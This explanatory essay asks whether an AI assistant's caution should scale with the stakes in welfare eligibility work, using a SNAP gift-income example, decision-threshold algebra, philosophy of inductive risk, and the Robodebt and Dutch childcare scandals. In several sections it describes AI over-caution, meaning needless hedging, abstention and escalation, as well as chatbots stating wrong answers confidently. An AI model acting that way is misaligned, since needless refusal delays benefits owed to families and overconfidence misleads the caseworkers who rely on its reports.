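# Should an AI assistant's caution scale with the stakes of the administrative decision it supports?

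## What would it mean for an assistant's caution to follow the stakes?

Public agencies have begun to give some of their paperwork to AI assistants, which use large language models to answer questions, summarise documents and carry out small tasks. In the United States, much of this work concerns benefits for people on low incomes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) described states rolling out chatbots to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks arrive in 2027, and agencies are giving some of the extra work to AI. The tasks range from ones that decide nothing to ones that affect whether a family can buy food. It seems natural to want an assistant to take more care where a mistake would hurt someone more, but we would still need to define "more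 care" and find a way to measure the harm.

### Two requests

Suppose a county office runs one AI assistant for all its staff. A clerk asks it to correct a benefit claimant's address. Later, a caseworker asks it whether another claimant's $200 cash gift from her aunt counts as income for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit once called food stamps.

The address is a routine record, an entry that decides nothing by itself, like a case note or a reason code. The answer about the gift feeds into an eligibility decision, which settles whether a person qualifies for a benefit, or for how much. Eligibility decisions are a kind of administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Canadian rules,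 a decision is partly automated even when an official makes the final decision, if a system supplied a recommendation, score or summary along the way. The rules therefore cover a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not a program that checks whether someone has filled in a form's mandatory fields, because that program neither assists nor replaces anyone's judgement.

The gift question does call for judgement. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Income and deductions*, counts all income from whatever source except for listed exclusions, which include income too irregular to anticipate, up to $30 a quarter; non-recurring lump sums such as tax refunds; need-based donations from private charities, up to $300 a quarter; loans; and rent that a relative pays directly to the landlord. A one-off cash gift looks a little like two of these, which may be why states differ on how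 to treat it. The State of Connecticut tells its SNAP staff to count a cash gift if it can be anticipated. The Washington Administrative Code's *Gifts*, in a copy certified in 2023, counts cash gifts above $30 a quarter in full, expected or not. If the aunt had bought a gift card for one particular shop, the DC Department of Human Services would not count it.

### What an error would cost

"Stakes" here means the harm an error would do to the people affected. The stakes depend on how severe, reversible and lasting the harm would be, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are.

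Severity is the size of the loss. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, puts the average SNAP benefit at $187 a month. Most households without an elderly or disabled member must have a gross income at or below 130 percent of the federal poverty level, so a family just under that line can lose its whole benefit, not just part of it, if a $200 gift is wrongly counted as income. Reversibility is whether the harm can be undone. A clerk can correct a mistyped street name, and an agency can pay back a lost benefit, but no one can restore the meals a family skipped in the meantime. Duration depends on how the caseworker records the gift. Recording it as a single receipt does limited damage, while recording it as $200 every month repeats the mistake until somebody reviews the case.

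The biggest change an assistant brings is in the number of people an error can affect. A caseworker who misreads the gift rule gets her own cases wrong, but an assistant can pass the same misreading to every caseworker who asks. On vulnerability, Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* notes that people often come to these services already short of food, health care or money. A $200 error that would annoy a household with savings is an emergency for one without.

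These components can conflict. Giving 50,000 people the wrong opening time for an office does trivial harm to each of them, but the total harm may not be trivial. No formula determines how many small harms equal one large one, so whoever configures the assistant has to make a partly political choice.

Stakes are also distinct from difficulty. A smudged house number can be hard to read but matter little, and a mistake in applying an income limit can matter a great deal even though the limit is easy to apply. The right level of caution depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

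### What caution looks like in a reply

Caution here means three adjustments an assistant can make. *Deference* is leaving the judgement to the responsible official instead of pressing or acting on the assistant's own conclusion. *Uncertainty disclosure* is telling the user how likely an answer is to be wrong, and why. *Escalation* is passing a case or question to a human with the authority to settle it.

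A sensible reply to the clerk might run:

> Changed to 14 Mill Street, Apartment 2. The ZIP code on file belongs to another town. Should I change that too?

The assistant does the work, discloses one specific doubt, defers to the clerk on the ZIP code and involves nobody else. For the caseworker, supposing that the office is in Washington State, a good reply is longer:

> The aunt's money probably counts as unearned income, because cash gifts above $30 a quarter count in full. I am sure of the rule but less sure of the facts. The money does not count if the aunt paid the landlord directly or expects it back. How to treat it is your decision. If the family says it was a loan and you can't tell whether it was, I suggest asking the policy unit before you reduce the benefit.

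"Probably" roughly states the likelihood, and the sentence about the landlord gives the reason for doubt, which the caseworker can check with one phone call. The reply leaves the finding to her. It proposes escalation only if a condition is met, so the policy unit doesn't have to consider a question that won't arise in most such cases.

The three adjustments need not change together. An assistant can express doubt about a case without escalating it, and it can escalate a case it has no doubt about, for instance because the law reserves the decision to a particular official. Abstention, which means declining to answer, ends the exchange, whereas escalation passes the question to somebody who can answer it.

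An assistant is over-cautious when it hedges, abstains or escalates even though the expected harm of doing so exceeds that of answering. Sending the clerk to a supervisor for every change of address would be over-cautious. Answering the gift question with only advice to consult the manual would very likely be over-cautious too, since the caseworker probably asked because she couldn't settle it from the manual, and the family waits while she looks again. When a household's food money depends on an answer, a late answer does more harm, just as a wrong one does.

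Over-caution is also harder to see than error, because agencies seldom publish the figures that would reveal it. Michigan's review tool, MiCARA, uses AI alongside fixed rules to look for mistakes before staff approve a SNAP case. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $8.60 a review. State officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly, so nobody outside the department can compare the gain with the delay that needless flags cause.

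### Calibration

An assistant's caution can follow the stakes only if its stated confidence is reliable. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Suppose the assistant answers 200 questions about gifts. It is well calibrated if it reports 95 percent confidence on 100 of them and gets 95 right, and reports 60 percent on the other 100 and gets 60 right. If it got only 70 right in the 95 percent group, it would be overconfident by 25 points there, and caseworkers who trusted the stated confidence would pass on 30 errors where they expected 5.

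Calibration alone is not enough for escalation, though, because the confidence figures must also differ between easy and hard questions. A rival assistant that gave the same 200 answers but marked every one 77.5 percent would also be calibrated, since 155 of the 200 are right. Suppose the office has time to send 100 questions to its policy unit, and the unit always answers correctly. With the assistant that separates its sure answers from its unsure ones, the office sends the 60 percent group and is left with 5 errors. With the rival, it has to choose at random, and an average of 22.5 errors remain.

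The probability an assistant states should not depend on the stakes. If it has a 90 percent chance of being right about the gift but reports 60 percent because a child's food is at issue, it is miscalibrated and has withheld the estimate the caseworker needs. The assistant can put more effort into explaining its doubt as the stakes rise. It can also raise its confidence threshold, which is how likely it must be to be right before it answers or acts without referral.

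An assistant's tone can mislead as badly as a wrong number. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a Digital Government Hub report on experiments with SNAP and Medicaid policy, found that web-based chatbots gave mixed results and often risked presenting incorrect information confidently.

### Four roles

How an error reaches a claimant depends on where the assistant stands in the process. Agencies now use assistants in at least four roles.

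When an assistant answers the public directly, nobody checks the answer before the person acts on it. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the UK's Government Digital Service, announced the official launch of GOV.UK Chat in the government's phone app on 14 May 2026. The tool answers from official guidance, tells users when to check the source and does not attempt to give advice. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported 90 percent accuracy, up from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark, and an answer rate of 88 percent on questions within scope. The accuracy standard is strict, since an answer that covers only part of a question can count as inaccurate. But 90 percent is an average across all topics, so it does not show whether answers about benefits are more reliable than answers about driving. The tool asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous,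 a change the team made after seeing users leave without an answer. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information, but as of March 2026 the tool offered only disclosure and abstention, and could not escalate by handing them over to one.

In the gift question, the assistant advises a caseworker, a trained person who may or may not catch a mistake before it affects the claimant. By December 2025, Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had completed a pilot of an Assistive Chatbot that retrieves programme rules for caseworkers and explains them in plain language. In May 2026, Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, and the AI developer Anthropic announced a pilot of a SNAP Policy Navigator, which is meant to base each response on verified federal, state and county policy. Connecticut and Washington differ so much on cash gifts that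 using the right state's rules matters at least as much as the model's general ability. According to StateScoop, the partners plan to extend the work to other tasks, including the review of eligibility documents.

*Drafting or summarising for an adjudicator.* An adjudicator is an official who decides a claim. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools for asylum officials, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that finds and summarises country policy. The search tool has since become available to all asylum decision-makers, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. In the trial of the interview tool, specialists read every summary before use and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, and 23 percent of users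 were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that officials cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim, but a summary could still influence the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a chatbot's output depends on what it shows and what it leaves out. An adjudicator can query a doubtful sentence in a summary but has to go back to the transcript to find a missing one, so disclosure in this role has to cover omissions.

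The address correction is a small example of an assistant acting in a case system, since the assistant changes a record instead of describing how to change it. Nava's form-filling assistant does this on a larger scale, taking data from several sources to complete benefit applications. Nava is building and piloting such agents with Imagine LA, a Los Angeles nonprofit, and a Riverside County commission for young children. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) described how the tool scans a form for missing information before it starts, flags the fields it has filled and explains where it got the data. The tool therefore discloses its work field by field, then defers to the caseworker, who approves the application for submission. The flags seem to mark an apartment number and a monthly income alike, whereas caution scaled to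 the stakes would treat them differently.

### The main positions

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about how to apply them. One view is that caution should scale with the stakes, so that the assistant corrects addresses on its own but defers, discloses and escalates more as potential errors become more harmful. Another is that the assistant should meet one high standard everywhere, because even mundane information from a government affects people's lives. The Roosevelt Institute makes this point with the example of a New York City chatbot that wrongly told journalists an employer could take a cut of workers' tips. A third view is that only favourable decisions should be automated, so that a system could grant a benefit but an official would make every refusal. The most restrictive view is that AI should not be used in high-stakes decisions at all.

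*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, stops short of that last position. In its tests, language models helped caseworkers trace themes through a family's file but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. The study concludes that the models should aid caseworkers' decisions and not replace them.

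## How sure should an assistant be before it answers alone?

All but the most restrictive of these positions let an assistant settle some questions without a human, so each needs a confidence threshold. The threshold is fixed if one high standard applies everywhere, and changes with the stakes if caution does. A few lines of algebra show how much it should change. Most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use and who chooses them.

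### A threshold from exam marking

Imagine an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and takes away λ points for a wrong answer. λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the error penalty. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

points. Abstention earns zero. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

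p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A penalty λ of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 9 gives 0.9, and a penalty of 99 gives 0.99. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the best policy is to guess every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI benchmarks have no penalty for errors and so reward bluffing. It proposes stating a threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the same formula solved for λ. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Other researchers have since used λ to test and train models.

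The rule is much older than language models. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow, who later worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule sets a penalty of 1 for an error and c for declining to classify, and it declines whenever the likeliest answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. The exam uses the same rule on a different scale. A right answer scores 1 + λ points more than a wrong one and one point more than abstaining, so c is 1/(1 + λ). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the penalty for declining as c(x), which can differ from one case x to the next. It can therefore depend on the stakes, since half an hour of a supervisor's time is much smaller relative to a grave error than to a trivial one.

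Chow's rule does not require an exact probability. If c is 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the assistant should answer at either a 0.88 or a 0.96 chance of being right, because both exceed the threshold of 0.8. Imprecise estimates are more of a problem when the threshold is high. To check whether answers marked 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time rather than 98, an office has to distinguish one error per hundred answers from two, which takes a lot of checked answers.

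### Adding the cost of a human

In an office, declining to answer isn't free. Somebody has to take up the question, and that person also makes mistakes. Let L be the cost of an error, r the cost of one referral, and h the share of referred cases that the human gets wrong. If the assistant acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it refers the case, the office pays r for certain and there is still an expected error cost of hL. Acting alone is cheaper when

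(1 − p)L < r + hL.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p > 1 − h − r/L.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the general result for two classifiers in a chain, where the cheaper model can pass an input to the more expensive one. Passing it on is worthwhile when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. With a perfect reviewer, h is zero and the formula becomes Chow's rule with c equal to r/L.

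Suppose, for illustration, that a referral costs $30, an error in an ordinary record costs $100, and a wrongful termination of benefits costs $3,000, which is roughly sixteen months of the average SNAP benefit.

| | Records error | Wrongful termination |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error (L) | $100 | $3,000 |
| Threshold with a perfect reviewer | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Threshold if the reviewer errs in 5% of cases | 0.65 | 0.94 |
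| Expected cost of acting alone at p = 0.90 | $10 | $300 |
| Expected cost of referring, with 5% reviewer error | $35 | $180 |

An assistant that is 90 percent sure should therefore correct the record itself and refer the termination. The cost of choosing wrongly is L multiplied by the distance between p and the threshold. Acting alone on the termination wastes $120, and referring the record wastes $25. Five needless record referrals therefore waste $125, slightly more than one termination that should have been referred, and an office may handle far more records than terminations.

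The threshold never rises above 1 − h, however large L becomes. If reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, then by this arithmetic alone, an assistant with a 96 percent chance of being right should act alone at any stakes. The law may still reserve the decision to an official, but a referral would then serve accountability rather than accuracy.

The $30 also leaves out the harm to the claimant from waiting. Suppose the $3,000 error is the wrongful refusal of a new application, and the family receives nothing while its case waits for review. If the wait does $150 of harm, a referral costs $180 and the threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.89. High stakes can therefore lower the threshold as well as raise it, because they can make waiting more harmful.

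### When the assumptions fail

The derivation gives every wrong answer the same cost. If a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful grant, each needs its own threshold.

It also assumes that the human's errors are independent of the assistant's, so reviewers do as well on the cases that are hard for the assistant as on the rest. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on the first model's confidence alone is optimal if the second has a constant error rate, but can go wrong if the second does poorly on the cases it receives. If a state's guidance doesn't settle how to treat the aunt's $200 gift, the assistant and the reviewer might each have a 60 percent chance of being right. A threshold of 0.94 would send the question to the reviewer, costing the office $30 without protecting the family any better. With the correct h for that case, 40 percent, the threshold at $3,000 is 0.59,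 and the assistant's 60 percent is already above that. A ruling from the policy unit would help, because it would settle the point for every such gift.

The assistant's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct can also be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence supports more than one answer, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. A well-calibrated probability accounts for ambiguity, but in a novel case the probability may be unreliable, so comparing it with a threshold tells the office little. The stricter benefit rules due in 2027 are likely to produce many novel cases at once, so an assistant needs a separate check for questions that its guidance doesn't cover.

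Often nobody knows L. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities and costs that practitioners rarely have, and proposes limiting the rate of rejections instead. An office can do the same by sending its policy unit the 100 least certain questions each week. But Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of referrals corresponds to some cost per referral, so the office still sets that cost implicitly. And if the office fills a fixed quota by uncertainty alone, a question about a street name can displace a slightly less uncertain one about a termination.

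### Small errors that repeat

In a single case, a $30 referral is never worth making to avoid a $20 error, so the formula gives a negative threshold and the assistant should go with its best guess. But an assistant that misreads a rule will probably misread it every time, and a $20 error in each of 50,000 cases adds up to $1 million.

Sending all 50,000 cases to a human would cost $1.5 million, more than the error would. Checking the assistant's reading of the rule once is much cheaper. Suppose policy staff can do this for $5,000 and always get it right. If the whole run counts as one decision, L is $1 million, r is $5,000 and the threshold is 0.995. An assistant that is 99 percent sure of its reading should therefore have it reviewed before starting, even though it shouldn't refer any individual cases.

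The result depends on the errors having a common cause. If clerks make independent typing slips in 1 percent of the 50,000 cases, the office can expect about 500 errors and $10,000 of harm. An assistant with a 1 percent chance of having misread the rule has the same expected harm, but with a 99 percent chance of no harm and a 1 percent chance of $1 million. Checking the assistant's reading of the rule once can remove that risk, while a single check does almost nothing about typing slips. So an office that sorts tasks by the harm in a single case will wrongly class the interpretation of a shared rule as low-stakes.

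### What the stakes should change

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the seriousness of a mistake should affect how much evidence a person demands. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the classic argument that it must. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly want more assurance that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

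*Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) collects the main replies. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and that whoever has to act decides how much probability is enough. Isaac Levi separated accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. Gregor Betz argued that scientists can qualify their claims and state the uncertainty.

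Rudner had anticipated the first of these. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.9 for a hypothesis means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9, and that a scientist needs enough evidence for that one too. The point has some force for an assistant, which has to stop looking for evidence at some stage and give a figure. It is a reason to look for longer when more is at stake, but not to report a lower figure than the evidence supports.

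High stakes can justify gathering more evidence, and that evidence changes the probability that the assistant is right. In the termination case, the assistant is 90 percent sure and reviewers err in 5 percent of cases. If a $5 phone call would raise its chance of being right to 97 percent, it could make the call and then act alone at an expected cost of $95 ($5 for the call and $90 for possible error), compared with $180 for a referral. For the $100 record, the same $5 call would reduce the expected cost of error by only $7, so it is hardly worth making.

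If the assistant instead lowered its stated probability because the case was serious, the office would count the stakes twice, since the threshold already accounts for them. An assistant that was really 97 percent sure might report 85 percent, fall below the 94 percent threshold and trigger a referral that costs twice as much as acting. The stakes can also affect how prominently a warning appears. A 10 percent doubt about an apartment number can go in a note at the end, but the same doubt about a termination should appear in the first line, with the fact that would resolve it.

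It is harder to set how sure an assistant should be when assistants usually say "probably" and not "0.87". Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they have to communicate their results. Somebody has to decide which probabilities count as "probably", and a caseworker may act on the word alone. An agency can limit the problem by setting the ranges once, say 70 to 90 percent for "probably", and using the same ranges whether the decision is about an address or a termination.

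Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject Rudner's conclusion. They argue that letting social values set the standard of evidence invites wishful thinking and makes agreement harder, since evidence can't settle people's disagreements about values. They also distinguish scientific judgements from practical decisions. An eligibility office makes practical decisions, so it can still set its threshold for action according to the stakes, though their argument counts against adjusting the probability estimate itself.

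### Does knowing depend on the stakes?

Philosophers have a related dispute about knowledge itself. In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath illustrate it with two cases from Keith DeRose. In the first, Keith wants to make a deposit on a Friday, but he drives past his bank, sees long queues and tells his wife that he'll come back tomorrow. He says he knows the bank opens on Saturdays because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the second, an important cheque will bounce if he doesn't make the deposit before Monday. His evidence and confidence are the same, but now he says that he doesn't know and had better go in and check.

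Both statements sound right. DeRose explains this by saying that "know" means something more demanding when the stakes are high. Fantl and McGrath think that high stakes can take away the knowledge itself. They argue that if Keith still knew that the bank would open, he would also know that waiting was his best option, and then he ought to wait. He plainly ought not to, so he doesn't know. Weatherson (2024) defends a related view at book length, that what people know depends on their interests. Critics dispute the step from knowing to acting. *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology* (Kim 2017) discusses the example of a responsible surgeon who may know from the chart that the left kidney has to come out and still be right to check again before operating.

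Experiments suggest that ordinary speakers mostly side with the critics. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave one of the two bank stories to each of 4,504 people in 15 countries. Among the 3,530 who understood what was at stake, 85 percent of those given the low-stakes version agreed that the man knew, as did 82 percent of those given the high-stakes version. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, a study of 17 populations, found that the stakes made no difference to whether people said "knows" when the story fixed the evidence, but that people asked for more evidence at high stakes when they had to say how much someone should gather before knowing. But Shurakov (2025), in *The stakes effect*, found that raising the stakes made people more likely to take back a claim to knowledge.

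An agency doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this. The second result from the 17 populations matches the case for the extra phone call, and most parties to the dispute don't think higher stakes change the probability. Jason Stanley does, because he holds that higher stakes can reduce a person's evidence. Fantl and McGrath find this hard to believe, because being offered a large bet on a die doesn't make a six any less likely. They seem right, and an assistant has even less reason to follow Stanley, since the official who reads its estimate may face different stakes from the claimant. The dispute does give a reason to distrust "I know" and "I'm sure" in an assistant's replies, because readers may take those words, unlike "90 percent", to mean different things in different cases.

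### Who may set the cost of an error?

Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a serious obstacle for someone designing a general test of language models, but less so for a county office, which knows its programme and its claimants. The office's difficulty is deciding who has the authority to set L, since a small change in it can decide whether thousands of families get a human review.

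The assistant should not choose L for itself, and an individual caseworker is poorly placed to choose it. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* makes a similar point about scientists, arguing that a serious concern for society counts against leaving individual researchers to weigh the social consequences of their work. Two caseworkers who chose different values of L would also treat identical families differently.

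In *RADE*, a proposed method for judging deployed language models by the net value they deliver, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) would not leave the choice of L to the operator alone either. An agency has an interest in low values of L, because they make more automation look acceptable. Abbas and colleagues suggest that regulators, independent overseers or the people who bear the risk should help set the losses, and that operators should publish them with reasons. They also want L to cover the damage to everyone affected, not only what the operator would have to pay. A benefits agency that wrongly withholds $200 from a family and later repays it loses almost nothing, but the family may have lost its electricity in the meantime.

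Some people will object that no dollar figure can represent the harm of a child going hungry, and Abbas and colleagues partly agree. They put a price only on harms that have a defensible common unit, such as wasted staff time. If a harm falls on people who never accepted the risk, or if its price would be guesswork, they set a maximum probability for it that the system must meet before any costs are weighed. Wrongful termination fits that description well. A limit of one wrongful termination in every 100 termination decisions would apply to the whole system, including its human reviewers, so an office whose reviewers err in 5 percent of cases couldn't meet it by referring every case to them.

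At any one moment, a fixed limit on error implies a price for each error. With perfect reviewers and $30 referrals, an office that requires 99 percent certainty acts as if a wrongful termination cost $3,000. But an office that sets a limit and one that sets a price respond differently when conditions change. If a backlog doubles the cost of a referral to $60, the office that uses a price will lower its threshold from 0.99 to 0.98, so the assistant may act alone with twice the chance of error. The office with a fixed limit has to hire reviewers or slow down. The limit therefore keeps a backlog from raising claimants' risk of a wrong decision, though they wait longer if the agency slows down instead of hiring. Abbas and colleagues add that such limits should hold for each affected group separately, because a system can meet its target on average while failing, for example, claimants who write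 in Spanish.

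## What went wrong in automated welfare systems?

A confidence threshold helps only if somebody estimates the chance of error and an official acts on the estimate. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US state of Michigan automated parts of their welfare decisions in the 2010s and early 2020s, and inquiries, auditors or courts later found serious faults in all four systems. Three of the systems applied fixed rules to records, and the Dutch one was a statistical model that scored applications for risk, so none of them was a language model.

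Three questions matter for each system: did it record any doubt about its results, did the agency demand stronger proof before doing greater harm, and would caution scaled to the stakes have prevented the damage? The answer to the third question varies considerably, because some of the damage came from laws and policies that a careful assistant could at most have questioned.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

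From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Australian law ties many benefits to what a claimant earns in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services spread that total evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the claimant had reported and invited the claimant to explain any difference. The department demanded the money back if the claimant gave no explanation or an unsatisfactory one.

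Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then leaves her job to study and claims a benefit for the other 13. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in that fortnight. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 (working) | Last 13 (studying) |
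|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | none | A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, or A$6,435 with the 10 percent penalty that the department could add, although she owes nothing. Averaging leaves her yearly income unchanged but moves A$13,000 of it from the months when she worked to the months when she didn't. If her employer had reported the dates of the job, the software would have put all her pay in the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers didn't have to report any period more precise than the financial year.

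Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the practice, was in much the same position, having worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. Her uneven income was not unusual. Peter Whiteford, who analysed payment records for the royal commission into the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy that very few claimants with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was under 3 percent for youth payments, around 5 percent for the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 percent for parenting payments.

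The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95 percent of people owed nothing. But a method that gets the amount right about 5 percent of the time fails almost any threshold for deciding debts alone, even one that isn't scaled to the stakes. Under the exam-marking rule, acting on such an answer makes sense only if the error penalty λ is below about 0.05, meaning that a wrong debt does less than about a nineteenth as much harm as a right one does good.

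### Silence as proof

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated discrepancies between tax and benefit records themselves. The royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how they took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year, looked for an innocent explanation, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required details from the employer. Robodebt set out to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate, that would have taken about 43 years, so the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the reviews.

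The department shifted the work of checking past income to claimants. It left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Reviews went back about five years, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some claimants couldn't get old payslips because their employer had gone out of business, and others didn't want to ask a former boss for them and reveal that they had been on benefits.

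In pilots in 2015, about 60 percent of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. When people did not respond in the full scheme, the software averaged their earnings and raised a debt. But silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people have discrepancies, 300 of them owe money, and 60 percent fail to reply whether or not they owe. Of the 600 silent people, 180 owe money, which is 30 percent, the same share as among all 1,000. Many letters went to old addresses, so people often failed to reply only because they had moved.

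Replying could be just as harmful. Some people logged on and confirmed that the yearly total was correct, as the letter had told them to, without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

The software treated a discrepancy as a debt unless the claimant disproved it, and the standard of proof didn't rise with the size of the demand or the claimant's vulnerability. More human involvement didn't fix this, because an official who has to apply the same formula to the same yearly total will arrive at the same false debt. In 2015 staff ran an early version of the scheme by hand, using averaging. In 2017 the department added a manual step before each averaged debt, but it continued to raise such debts until November 2019.

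### Warnings that changed nothing

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said there would be no change to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments.

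Later warnings did not stop the averaging either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her managers and, in January 2017, to the head of the department. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials withheld information, and in April 2017 he reported that the system met the legal requirements. Ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that the system was lawful.

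People inside and outside the department therefore disclosed their doubts and escalated them, as a cautious assistant should, but the officials with authority to settle the matter didn't want to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

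Two court cases stopped the averaging. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to zero and so avoided a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. That advice led the government to settle the second case, Amato's. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The settlement included a Federal Court declaration that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion.

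Compensation took much longer. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 claimants. The government also plans to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without that exemption, the compensation could have reduced a claimant's current benefit.

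The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended wider reforms: a consistent legal framework for automated government services, published algorithms and a body to audit them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government agreed only to consider the framework and the audit body. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose article on averaging helped prompt legal advice against it in 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

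### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit system went further than Robodebt, because the tax authority could demand repayment of a whole year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. The benefit covers part of what parents pay registered providers. About 583,000 households received it, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority paid it in advance, based on parents' own estimates, and checked later.

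The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it received higher risk scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The official who handled a selected case saw the score but not the information behind it, so they couldn't tell whether a missing document or the applicant's nationality had raised it. The system also didn't measure how uncertain the score was.

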